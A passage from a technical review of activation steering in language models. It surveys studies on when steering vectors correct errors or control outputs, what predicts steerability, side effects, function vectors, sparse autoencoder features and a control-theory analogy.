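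Liu then tried 29 steering settings, which varied the direction, strength and layers, on a test set of 1,273 questions (1,175 for some settings). Twenty-one settings changed accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the other eight lowered it by 2.6 to 12.1 points. The best setting gained 1.8 points, well within the noise, since the unsteered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Nine settings on Qwen 2.5 7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

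The table compares two of the 29 settings with two other interventions. The counts in its first two rows are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Intervention on Llama 3.1 8B | Corrected | Disrupted | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with a direction for the type of error | 142 | 144 | −0.2 |
| Steering with the direction shared by all error types | 125 | 279 | −12.1 |
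| Erasing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | −3.6 |
| Learned nonlinear change | 140 | 104 | +2.8 |

The even counts in the first row are not evidence of a useful effect, because two unsteered runs with the same accuracy would also have them.

The shared direction is the average of three differences, each between right answers and one type of error: overthinking, missing facts or faulty logic. Adding it should make hidden states look more like those behind right answers, but performance fell by 12.1 points. Liu attributes this to the direction overlapping with the computation the model needs to answer at all. Part of the damage may have a simpler cause, since this kind of steering shifted the model's answers towards a single option, which made up between a third and a half of all answers in the conditions Liu examined closely.

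Erasure gives better evidence of entanglement because it doesn't involve choosing a strength. Liu removed the component of the layer-16 hidden states that lies along the mean difference between right answers and overthinking errors. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing a component that carried only the error should have helped or done nothing. In a test on 300 questions, removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and the most harmful removal lowered it by 2.0 points.

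That control is somewhat lenient. A random direction among 4,096 dimensions usually carries very little of the variation between hidden states, so removing it hardly changes them. A stricter control would remove an unrelated direction along which the states vary just as much. The paper's abstract calls the method LEACE, but the paper does not test full LEACE, which accounts for how the hidden states vary. A version that partly adjusts for this variation lost 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

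Liu considers a second explanation of the erasure result equally plausible. The direction may be part of correct reasoning, with no separate error signal mixed into it. A probe could still use it to detect errors, much as a low fuel gauge predicts that a car will stop. A better method might separate two signals that share a direction and change only one, but that repair would not be possible if there is only one signal.

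If the probe identified errors that steering could fix, steering should have helped most on the questions where the probe was most confident. Liu reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering on each question. The paper doesn't describe how Liu calculated this figure, and a probe this weak might show no correlation even if a better one would.

The only significant gain came from a small neural network that computes a different change for each hidden state. Liu trained it to move overthinking states towards the average state for correct answers, while leaving correct-answer states mostly unchanged. It moved the overthinking states half of the way and raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), which suggests that the entanglement is only partial. But this was one success after dozens of failures, and the gain is smaller than the spread between unsteered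 runs, so the result needs to be replicated.

### The specificity ratio

To measure entanglement, Liu proposes a specificity ratio. It splits a direction *v* into a part *v_s* that lies along the shared error direction and a remainder at right angles to it, and computes

*specificity = ‖v − v_s‖² / ‖v‖²*

The ratio is 0 if *v* lies entirely along the shared direction and 1 if the two are at right angles. The overthinking direction had a ratio of 0.119, so about 88% of its squared length lies along the shared direction. The refusal direction, which can make a model decline requests, had a ratio of 0.999. Liu suggests that steering is more likely to work when the ratio is high, because the push then disturbs less of the computation behind correct answers.

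Liu acknowledges that two cases can't validate a predictor. Refusing a request and answering a medical question differ in many other ways. For example, a model mostly settles whether to refuse at the start of its reply, whereas a medical answer depends on hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Any such difference would predict the two outcomes as well as the proposed predictor does.

The refusal score is also less informative than it looks, because the shared direction is an average over medical errors, which have little to do with refusal. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a random direction would also score above 0.999, and random directions rarely steer anything. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's score fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335. Steering also changed refusal only modestly. At the best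 setting, refusals rose from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline requests, and steering in the opposite direction had no effect.

The ratio also doesn't explain the largest contrast in the results. Steering with the directions for each type of error left accuracy unchanged, while steering with the shared direction lowered it by 12.1 points. Yet a specificity of 0.119 means that the directions for each type differ from the shared one by only about 20°.

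### Reading late, steering early

Most of the overthinking probe's weak signal appears while the model writes its answer. When Liu trained the probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, its balanced accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 62.3% at the end of the answer.

In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger signal in a simpler task. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can reach 425 from 10, 50 and 75 by computing 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. The model writes out every step, including dead ends and returns to earlier states. Early in the solution, probes could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Some of that rise is expected, because more of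 the solution is already in the text by then.

The team then built steering directions from probes and mean differences, and optimised vectors directly to make correct answers more likely. None consistently improved the model's reasoning. As with faulty code, the right next step depends on the particular problem, but a fixed direction contains no information about which numbers to combine.

Steering may also stop working once the text already written determines the answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama 3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* In one of their test problems, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly, but then wrote that it would calculate the "loss" and answered with a 3%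 loss.

Zur and colleagues sampled many continuations at every token to estimate how likely each final answer still was. The word "loss" sharply shifted the odds from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well up to that word but almost never worked after it. Across the tokens of this solution, steering tended to work better where the right answer was more likely without steering, with a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), an earlier study of GPT-3.5, also found single tokens that suddenly make one final answer far more likely.

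If this pattern is general, reading gets easier as an answer takes shape while steering gets harder. The evidence that steering gets harder is thin, since Zur and colleagues steered one small model on four problems. They also found some reason to think useful readouts could come earlier. On ten problems, a probe on Llama's hidden states predicted the odds of each final answer better than a probe on another model's states for the same text (an error of 0.11 against 0.19). Llama's states therefore seem to contain information about the possible outcomes that the text alone does not show.

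Steering early in an answer can also do more harm, because more of the text is still to come. In Liu's test, steering only the first half of each answer lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 7.0 for steering only the second half. But steering the whole answer also lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. It is odd that this did less damage than steering the first half alone, so the difference may be noise.

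Liu tested on 300 questions whether it helps to steer only when a correctness probe, checked at every token, indicated a likely error. Constant steering corrected 39 answers and disrupted 63, while the best version with the probe corrected 45 and disrupted 37, which was not a significant gain. The probe was trained on finished answers, and in the middle of an answer it rated 93% of tokens as more likely wrong than right, so it gave little guidance about when to steer.

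### Models that counteract steering

Some models return to the question even while steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and mathematical topics while boosting an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability.

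Llama 3.3 70B recovered in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. A control experiment suggests that reading its own off-topic words is enough to make the large model restart, so it need not be detecting interference with its hidden states. When the team gave an unsteered copy of the model the same off-topic text to continue, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering.

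How the model stays on topic after correcting itself is less clear. Under steering, responses with no helpful text before them had an average relevance score of 8.7. The score rose to 30.4 when the model continued from on-topic text, and to 54.5 for text that followed its own corrections. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, but McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a circuit that monitors for steering.

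This kind of resistance probably explains few of the failed corrections. It is rare, most of those failures involved much smaller models, and the steering that models resisted was deliberately irrelevant to the question. Nobody knows whether models would also resist a push towards the right answer.

A more ordinary obstacle to steering is a large margin between two possible outputs. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the "minus" direction from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and changed only 10 of 281 wrong minuses. On determinants, Phi-4's log-odds typically favored the wrong sign by 17.8, or about 50 million to one, and about 15 layers contributed to that margin. The team had located the decision in Phi-4 at least as precisely as in the other four models, but Phi-4's decision was the hardest to change.

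### States that no prompt can produce

Stronger steering can overcome a large margin, but it also moves the hidden state further from those the model produces in ordinary use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered state almost never exactly matches a state produced by any prompt.

A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts up to a fixed length, so only finitely many prompts exist, and each produces one hidden state at a given layer and token. A steered state *h + a·v* can match one of these natural states only if *a·v* is exactly the difference between two of them. Mishra and colleagues prove that this almost never happens by treating the squared distance between the steered state and a natural one as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a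 set of weights with probability 0. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which it isn't zero.

The theorem covers mean differences computed from at least two examples per class. With only one example per class, adding the difference to the second example's state gives exactly the first example's state. Even when someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

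The result is limited evidence about why corrections fail. It rules out an exact match between a steered state and a natural one, but the two could still be so close that the model behaves identically. Even a push too small to affect the model's behavior would create a state that no prompt can produce. The proof also doesn't account for the rounding of numbers in real computers. In experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, a search recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but found no match for steered ones. The natural state closest to a steered one usually came from the original prompt, so in most cases steering had not moved the state near that of a different prompt.

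A larger steering push is more likely to disturb other computations, and the push sometimes has to be unnaturally large to work. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether mean-difference steering recreates the state a model naturally has when it performs the intended task. In two combinations of model and task, inserting that natural state at one layer produced less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers. Steering was similarly ineffective when the push was only as large as the natural difference between the states, so when steering did work, it did so without recreating the natural state.

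### Side effects on other behaviours

Entanglement also affects behaviours other than answering correctly. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours including conciseness, thoroughness and refusal. For two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B, they built mean-difference directions, steered with each one at several strengths, and had another AI model rate every response for all 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 directions reliably changed their target behaviour.

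Each of these directions also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, or 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points. A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounts for about 64% of the variation in the effects.

A common safety check measures the angle between two steering directions, on the assumption that if they are nearly at right angles, steering along one will have little effect on the other's behaviour. The best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects are not symmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both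 ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The angle is the same whichever direction comes first, so it can't predict both effects. A nearly right angle with the refusal direction was also no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that needs no steered text. They fit a linear map *W* from hidden states at the steering layer to those a few layers later, and train a probe *r* for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering direction *v* on that behaviour is

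*r·(Wv)*

This forecast uses a mean difference for the behaviour being changed and a probe for the behaviour being monitored, so swapping the two behaviours gives a different result. Among the 10% of side effects with the largest predictions, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

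The forecast is less useful for predicting the size of a side effect. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other steering directions identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but measuring that sensitivity requires steering. Across whole lists of side effects, the rank correlation between forecast and measurement was only 0.27 to 0.39, even though the team tested only behaviours that their probes could read well. The ratings are also uncertain. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, but people who rated responses without knowing the AI's scores reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

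## Can anyone predict where steering will work?

How well a steering vector works depends on the behaviour, the prompt, the layer and the strength. Several measurements predict part of this variation, but each has been shown to work only for a narrow kind of steering, and none predicts whether steering will correct an error.

### How much steerability varies

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran an early broad test of steering. They built mean-difference vectors for 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a trait that an AI model might have, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the option that showed the trait. They then fitted a line through the results and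 used its slope as their measure of steerability. A negative slope meant that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way (a negative slope) on some questions in every dataset, and on nearly half the questions in several. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the option that showed the trait was A or B, even though the team had balanced these details when they built the vectors. Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on how a dataset presents it, than on the model. Vectors also carried over to new prompts better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer models towards things they don't already do.

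*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. It steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding mean-difference vectors at layer 15, and used GPT-4.1 to rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
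| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. The choice of layer could also explain their results. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets every layer retrieve facts about her, while a vector added at layer 15 may come too late for that. Steering also made responses much less relevant and coherent than prompting did. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88.

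Bas and Novak also tested whether vectors work better when the positive and negative examples are further apart. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and steering success was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the later *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability across model families, even after controlling for major confounders. Some of its measures divide the mean difference by the spread within each class, or check whether individual examples point the same way as the average. Bas and Novak used only the raw size of the difference, which they describe in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. The two results are compatible because the average difference can be large even when individual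 examples disagree a lot. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies similar measures and lists predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour alone as a long-term aspiration.

Both of the broad surveys also steered at one fixed layer per model. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layer depends strongly on the concept, so testing a single layer can make a steerable concept look unsteerable. Tan and colleagues tried every layer first and found that nearly the same one was best for many datasets. But all their questions ended in a choice between two short options, and the model may make that kind of choice at the same depth whatever the topic.

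### Billa's accessibility profile

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposed a test that needs no steering and, for its main part, no training. It uses prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," followed by "Thursday". At each layer, Billa applies the logit lens and calculates the share of prompts for which the right answer ranks first among all tokens. This share is the concept's linear accessibility at that layer.

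In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, this measure was zero up to layer 15 for all of Billa's first five prompt families (sequences, arithmetic, geography, word changes and analogies). It then rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. It peaked at 0.711 for sequences and 0.280 for geography.

Next, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to adjust the hidden state before it reached the output layer. With this help, the score for sequences rose to 0.954 and the score for geography to 1.000. Billa takes the difference between the two scores as the amount of information that is present but not yet in a form the output layer can use, and distinguishes three cases:

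- If even the nonlinear network can't find the answer, the concept is absent at that layer, and no steering method can work there.
- If the network finds the answer but the logit lens doesn't, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. Mean-difference steering fails, although a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If the logit lens finds the answer, mean-difference steering works.

The evidence for distinguishing the first two cases is weaker than it looks. Gemma answered only 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly, so a network that gets all of them right may have learned some of the answers in training rather than read them from the hidden state. Billa did not train a control network on shuffled labels to check for this.

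To test the profile, Billa chose a target answer for each family, such as "9" for arithmetic. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between prompts whose answer is 9 and the other prompts. Billa added it to the activations of the other prompts and measured how much more likely "9" became.

Across the original, varied families, accessibility hardly predicted steerability (rank correlation 0.18, not significant). Billa argued that these families differed in too many other ways, such as the number of possible answers, and built 25 controlled families. Each has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with equal numbers of prompts and the same style of wording. Across these families, the rank correlation between peak accessibility and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

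Much of that correlation comes from families where both numbers are close to zero. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three other models. The profile is therefore good at identifying concepts where steering won't work and, in some models, at ranking those where it will. The weak result on varied families still matters because the concepts people want to steer in practice don't come in matched pairs.

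The pair "even" and "odd" was an exception, because the logit lens found the right answer 27% of the time but steering had almost no effect. When Billa applied the output layer to the steering vector itself, the target word "odd" ranked below 13,000th. For pairs that steered well, such as "Europe" and "Asia", the target ranked in the top few. Adding one of these vectors late in the model raises the target's score almost directly, which explains why a readout through the output layer predicts the effect of steering.

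Billa also compared ways to choose the layer. The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target answer in Gemma 2 2B.

| Family | Best layer | Chosen by logit lens | Always second to last | Chosen by trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The trained probe predicted where steering would work poorly for sequences and fairly well for arithmetic. It classified more than 93% of examples correctly at every layer, including the first, so its accuracy did little to show where to steer. The logit lens did much better, but so did always steering at the second-to-last layer, which came close to the best result in four of the five families. For geography, the logit lens found the best layer only because Billa excluded the final one, where the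 readout behaves oddly.

But late layers are not always best. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, steering for truthfulness had almost stopped working by layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers. Billa's advice applies when the aim is to make the model produce a particular word.

The profile also predicts whether steering can control the model's output, not whether it can correct a wrong answer. Steering counts as a success here if it makes the model say "9" when the answer is something else. In a demonstration, the same method made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". On prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, the logit lens found the right answer at most 17% of the time, compared with 47% to 95% on prompts it answered correctly. By Billa's criterion, then, steering usually can't reach the right answer on the prompts that Gemma gets wrong.

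### Function vectors

The results in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) mostly contradicted Nadaf's expectation that steering would fail wherever the logit lens could not find the answer. Billa's profile implies much the same expectation.

Nadaf used function vectors, which come from giving a model the same questions with and without worked examples. For country capitals, one set of prompts has five worked examples before the question, and the other has only the question. The function vector is the mean difference between the two sets' hidden states at the last token. Adding it to the hidden state for a question without examples should make the model answer as if it had seen them.

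The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into Spanish, on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight wordings, or templates. Nadaf tested each vector on the template it came from and on the seven others. The tests on other templates covered 4,032 ordered pairs across all tasks and models.

The results were hard to predict. Nadaf predicted a range of accuracy for each task before running any model, and all 12 averages came out above their range. Nadaf expected turning a word into capitals to succeed at most 5% of the time, and the average was 47%. The reported scores use the best layer and strength, which inflates them somewhat, but not enough to explain a difference this large.

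The angle between two templates' vectors was no better at predicting whether a vector would transfer between them. After accounting for the task, it explained at most another 1.1% of the variation. How well a vector worked on its own template did predict transfer, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Steering also worked best on tasks the model could already do to some extent without examples.

Nadaf then sorted the 72 combinations of task and model by whether steering worked and whether the logit lens could find the answer. The lens counted as successful if, at some layer, its top ten tokens included the answer's first token for more than 10% of questions. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. Steering succeeded but the lens failed in 10, and the lens succeeded but steering failed in only 3.

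The imbalance between 10 and 3 depends on how accuracy is calculated. Under the paper's stated rule, a task is steerable if its average accuracy over the eight templates is above 10%, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best template. Applying the stated rule to the paper's tables leaves 9 of the 10 surprising combinations, which steer without being readable, but raises the number that are readable without steering from 3 to 8. Three of those 8 involve a sentiment task in which the readout only has to choose between two options, so guessing would pass the 10% threshold.

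In a follow-up, Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network to find the answers in the hidden state and tested it on questions it had not seen. As a control, he trained an identical network on shuffled answers. The first network found the answer in five of the ten cases. For the first letter of a word in the chat version of Gemma, the right answer was in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. In these five cases, the hidden state contained the information in a form that the output layer could not read.

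The test was too weak to show that the other five cases are invisible to every decoder, as Nadaf describes them. Three of them involve the colours of objects. The data contain only about eight colours, so a network that lists them all will nearly always have the right one in its top ten, whether or not it can read anything. Another involves synonyms, where a network trained on a few dozen words has to produce new ones. The same kind of network scored zero on country capitals in the base version of Gemma, although the logit lens found the capital 93% of the time.

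### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies built their vectors from mean differences. Billa's compares prompts with one answer to prompts with other answers, so it points towards an answer. Nadaf's compares prompts with and without worked examples, and averages over many answers. A single function vector made Llama name the right capital for most of the countries in the test, which it could not have done by pushing towards any one city. The vector seems instead to start a computation that the later layers carry out.

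If this reading is right, the two kinds of vector should favor different tokens when passed through the output layer, and they do. Billa's effective vectors rank their target word near the top. Nadaf's effective vectors mostly produce fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average no more than 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The vectors also work at different layers. Billa's worked in the last few layers of Gemma 2 2B and had no effect in the middle layers. For country capitals in Llama, Nadaf's worked best around layer 5 or 6 of 32, which leaves the model many later layers to find the answer. The contrast is smaller for other tasks, since the best layer was on average about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Gemma.

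As further evidence, Billa's paper reports that a refusal direction in a small chat model already worked at the middle layer, where answer vectors had failed in other models. Refusing is a way of handling a request rather than a particular word, so a refusal direction should behave more like a function vector.

Nadaf's readouts also came from unsteered runs, which resolves much of the remaining conflict. A base model that sees "The capital of France is" may well continue with a description of the city. If it isn't about to name Paris, there is no reason for the logit lens to find "Paris" in its hidden states. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of Mistral's chat version, the share of object colours it could read rose from 1% to 92% once the vector had started the task.

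In Llama, by contrast, the logit lens rarely showed the answer even with steering. The steered base model named the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the capital was in the lens's top ten for at most 7.8% of countries at any layer. Nadaf suggests that the vector works through a channel that the lens doesn't detect. A simpler explanation is that the two were scored differently. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas the lens was checked only at the first. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own prediction of the next token, so if these were successful runs, the model must usually have written something else before the capital.

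The two papers do conflict on Billa's broader claim that no steering method can work where the answer is absent. A function vector starts a computation, so it doesn't need the answer to be present already. Billa's profile is therefore a test for answer vectors, and a low score is weak evidence of whether a function vector would work. Neither paper tested the other's kind of vector on its own tasks, which would be the most direct check.

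Nadaf's result is also compatible with the many studies in which a trained probe detects an error that steering can't correct. Nadaf counts something as readable only if the model is already close to outputting it, and trained probes can detect far more than that. The triage probe, for instance, detected dangers almost perfectly, although words such as "emergency" ranked far down in the logit lens. Such a danger would count as unreadable in Nadaf's study, so the 3 cases out of 72 don't show how often steering fails after a trained probe succeeds. The failures also differ, because a function vector gets a model to start a task it can already do, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer has started the task and made a mistake partway through.

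### Features that read and features that write

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has separate weights for reading and steering. The encoder weights determine when the feature becomes active, and the decoder weights determine what it adds to the hidden state. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it, so the name describes only what the feature detects.

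Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, devised a score for each role. They applied the logit lens to a feature's decoder weights to get the 20 tokens it should promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they boosted the feature while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the best-ranked token from the list became. This takes a single run of the model.

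One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Weak steering with it did nothing, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In a sample of 100 features per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, those in the last third had high output scores, and many in between had neither. A feature chosen because it detects a concept well will therefore often steer badly.

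Choosing features by output score instead roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the intended tokens, while choosing the same number at random did not help. This test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. In Arad and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 9B, selection raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, a factor of 1.9, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a factor of 1.2. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower autoencoder scores published in the AxBench paper. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07.

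The output score has the same limit as Billa's profile. It measures whether particular words become more likely, so it would probably filter out a feature that works like a function vector and starts a computation without promoting any recognisable word.

### Output language

Some properties are easy both to read and to steer. One is the language a model writes in, as Srivastav (2026) showed in *Steering the Language Axis* using seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. Srivastav ran sentences and their translations through each model, found the main directions along which the hidden states varied, and kept the one that best separated the two languages.

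Steering along this direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B raised the share of Chinese characters in its replies from almost nothing to 99%, while a random push of the same size raised it to only 3%. Steering the opposite way reduced the share from 89% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 87%. Steering fully switched six of the models between English and Chinese, with at least one setting that worked each way. The largest model, which Srivastav tested at only a few layers, also responded.

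Language may be so easy to steer because the same change, such as switching to Chinese, works for every prompt, whereas each faulty program needs its own repair. The model can also already write well in both languages, so steering only has to switch it from one to the other.

Even here, it was hard to predict where steering would work. The effective layers depended on the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the change. Steering Qwen from English to Spanish worked in two separate groups of layers, around 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. Steering towards English worked in a wider range of settings than steering away from it. In Qwen 3.5 9B, 82.5% of the replies steered from Chinese to English were in the right language without much repetition, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction worked consistently better.

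Every model that Srivastav tested at all depths also broke down under strong steering in its later layers, typically from about three quarters of the way through. Billa's best layers in Gemma were in that part of the model. Billa mainly measured the probability of one token, which would not show whether the rest of the text became repetitive.

Srivastav also gave the small Qwen model 200 school science questions to measure how the change of language affected its accuracy. It answered 92% correctly without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy to 80.5%, mainly because 13% of replies no longer contained a valid answer. Under strong steering, every reply was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer. A plain instruction to use Chinese worked less reliably but lowered accuracy only to 85.5%.

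### Predicting success from the first few tokens

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start steering and predict the outcome from its early effects, whereas the methods so far try to predict success before steering starts. They generated 1.4 million steered replies with three small models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. An AI judge labeled each reply as missing the concept, successfully steered, or incoherent.

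Across all strengths, steering worked in 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method. Formatting, such as using emojis or capital letters, was the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%. Steering the model to ask a clarifying question or adopt a persona worked about twice as often. The range of useful strengths varied widely between concepts. For some, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no visible effect to nonsensical output.

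To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens. They ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the hidden states at several layers. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference comes from the steering. A set of decision trees used these differences to predict which of the three groups the full reply would fall into.

With mean-difference steering, the predictions had a macro-F1 of about 0.8 for concepts in the training data and 0.72 for new ones. With vectors made from probe weights, the score for new concepts was 0.65 to 0.69. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction the hidden states had moved mattered more than the distance. The predictor was best at identifying replies that would turn into nonsense, with about nine in ten classified correctly. It was worse at identifying successful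 replies, classifying 20% to 37% of them as too weakly steered.

The predictions are accurate enough that finding a good steering strength takes much less computation. Fan and colleagues ranked the strengths for each prompt by predicted success, generated full replies for up to 20 of them, and stopped when the judge found one that worked. The search found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating 11% as many tokens. It would be less useful for correcting factual errors, because it needs a judge that can recognise success, and a judge that can recognise the right answer could often supply it without steering.

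## Does a more accurate readout give better control?

Some steering methods, such as KAPPA, use a readout to decide how far to push each hidden state, but a more accurate readout does not necessarily give better control. Control engineers have treated measuring a system and moving it as separate problems since about 1960, and their theory includes a simple example in which better measurement does not improve control.

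### Observability and controllability

The standard model in control theory describes a system by a list of numbers *x*, called its state, which changes in steps:

*x′ = Ax + Bu*

*y = Cx*

Here *x′* is the state at the next step, *u* is an input an operator chooses, and *y* is the output a sensor measures. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* describes which parts of the state the input directly affects, and *C* describes which parts the sensor measures.

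The system is observable if the known inputs and the outputs over time are enough to work out the state. It is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. For a state with *n* entries, the system is observable if the rows of *C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹* have rank *n*, meaning *n* of them are linearly independent. It is controllable if the columns of *B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B* have rank *n*.

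Suppose a state has two entries and *A* = diag(0.9, 0.5), so that without input the first entry keeps 90% of its value at each step and the second keeps half. The sensor measures their sum, *C* = (1, 1), and the input changes only the first, *B* = (1, 0). If the entries start at 2 and 4 and the operator does nothing, the first two outputs are 6 and 3.8. No other starting values would give these outputs, because the two entries shrink at different rates. The system also passes the rank test for observability, because the rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5) are independent. But the columns for controllability, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), have rank 1. The second entry will go from 4 to 2 to 1 whatever the operator does, and a better sensor would not change that.

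An accurate estimate of the second entry still helps the operator control the output. To make the next output zero, the operator sets *u* to −3.8, which cancels the contributions of both entries. An operator who believed the second entry was 5 would choose −4.3 and get an output of −0.5. Swapping *B* and *C* gives the opposite system, in which the operator can move both entries but can never learn the second from the output.

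### Where the analogy breaks down

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing body of work that applies these ideas to language models. The ideas best fit models such as Mamba, which carry a hidden state from token to token using an update much like the one above. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies graded versions of both tests to Mamba, treating the tokens as the input.

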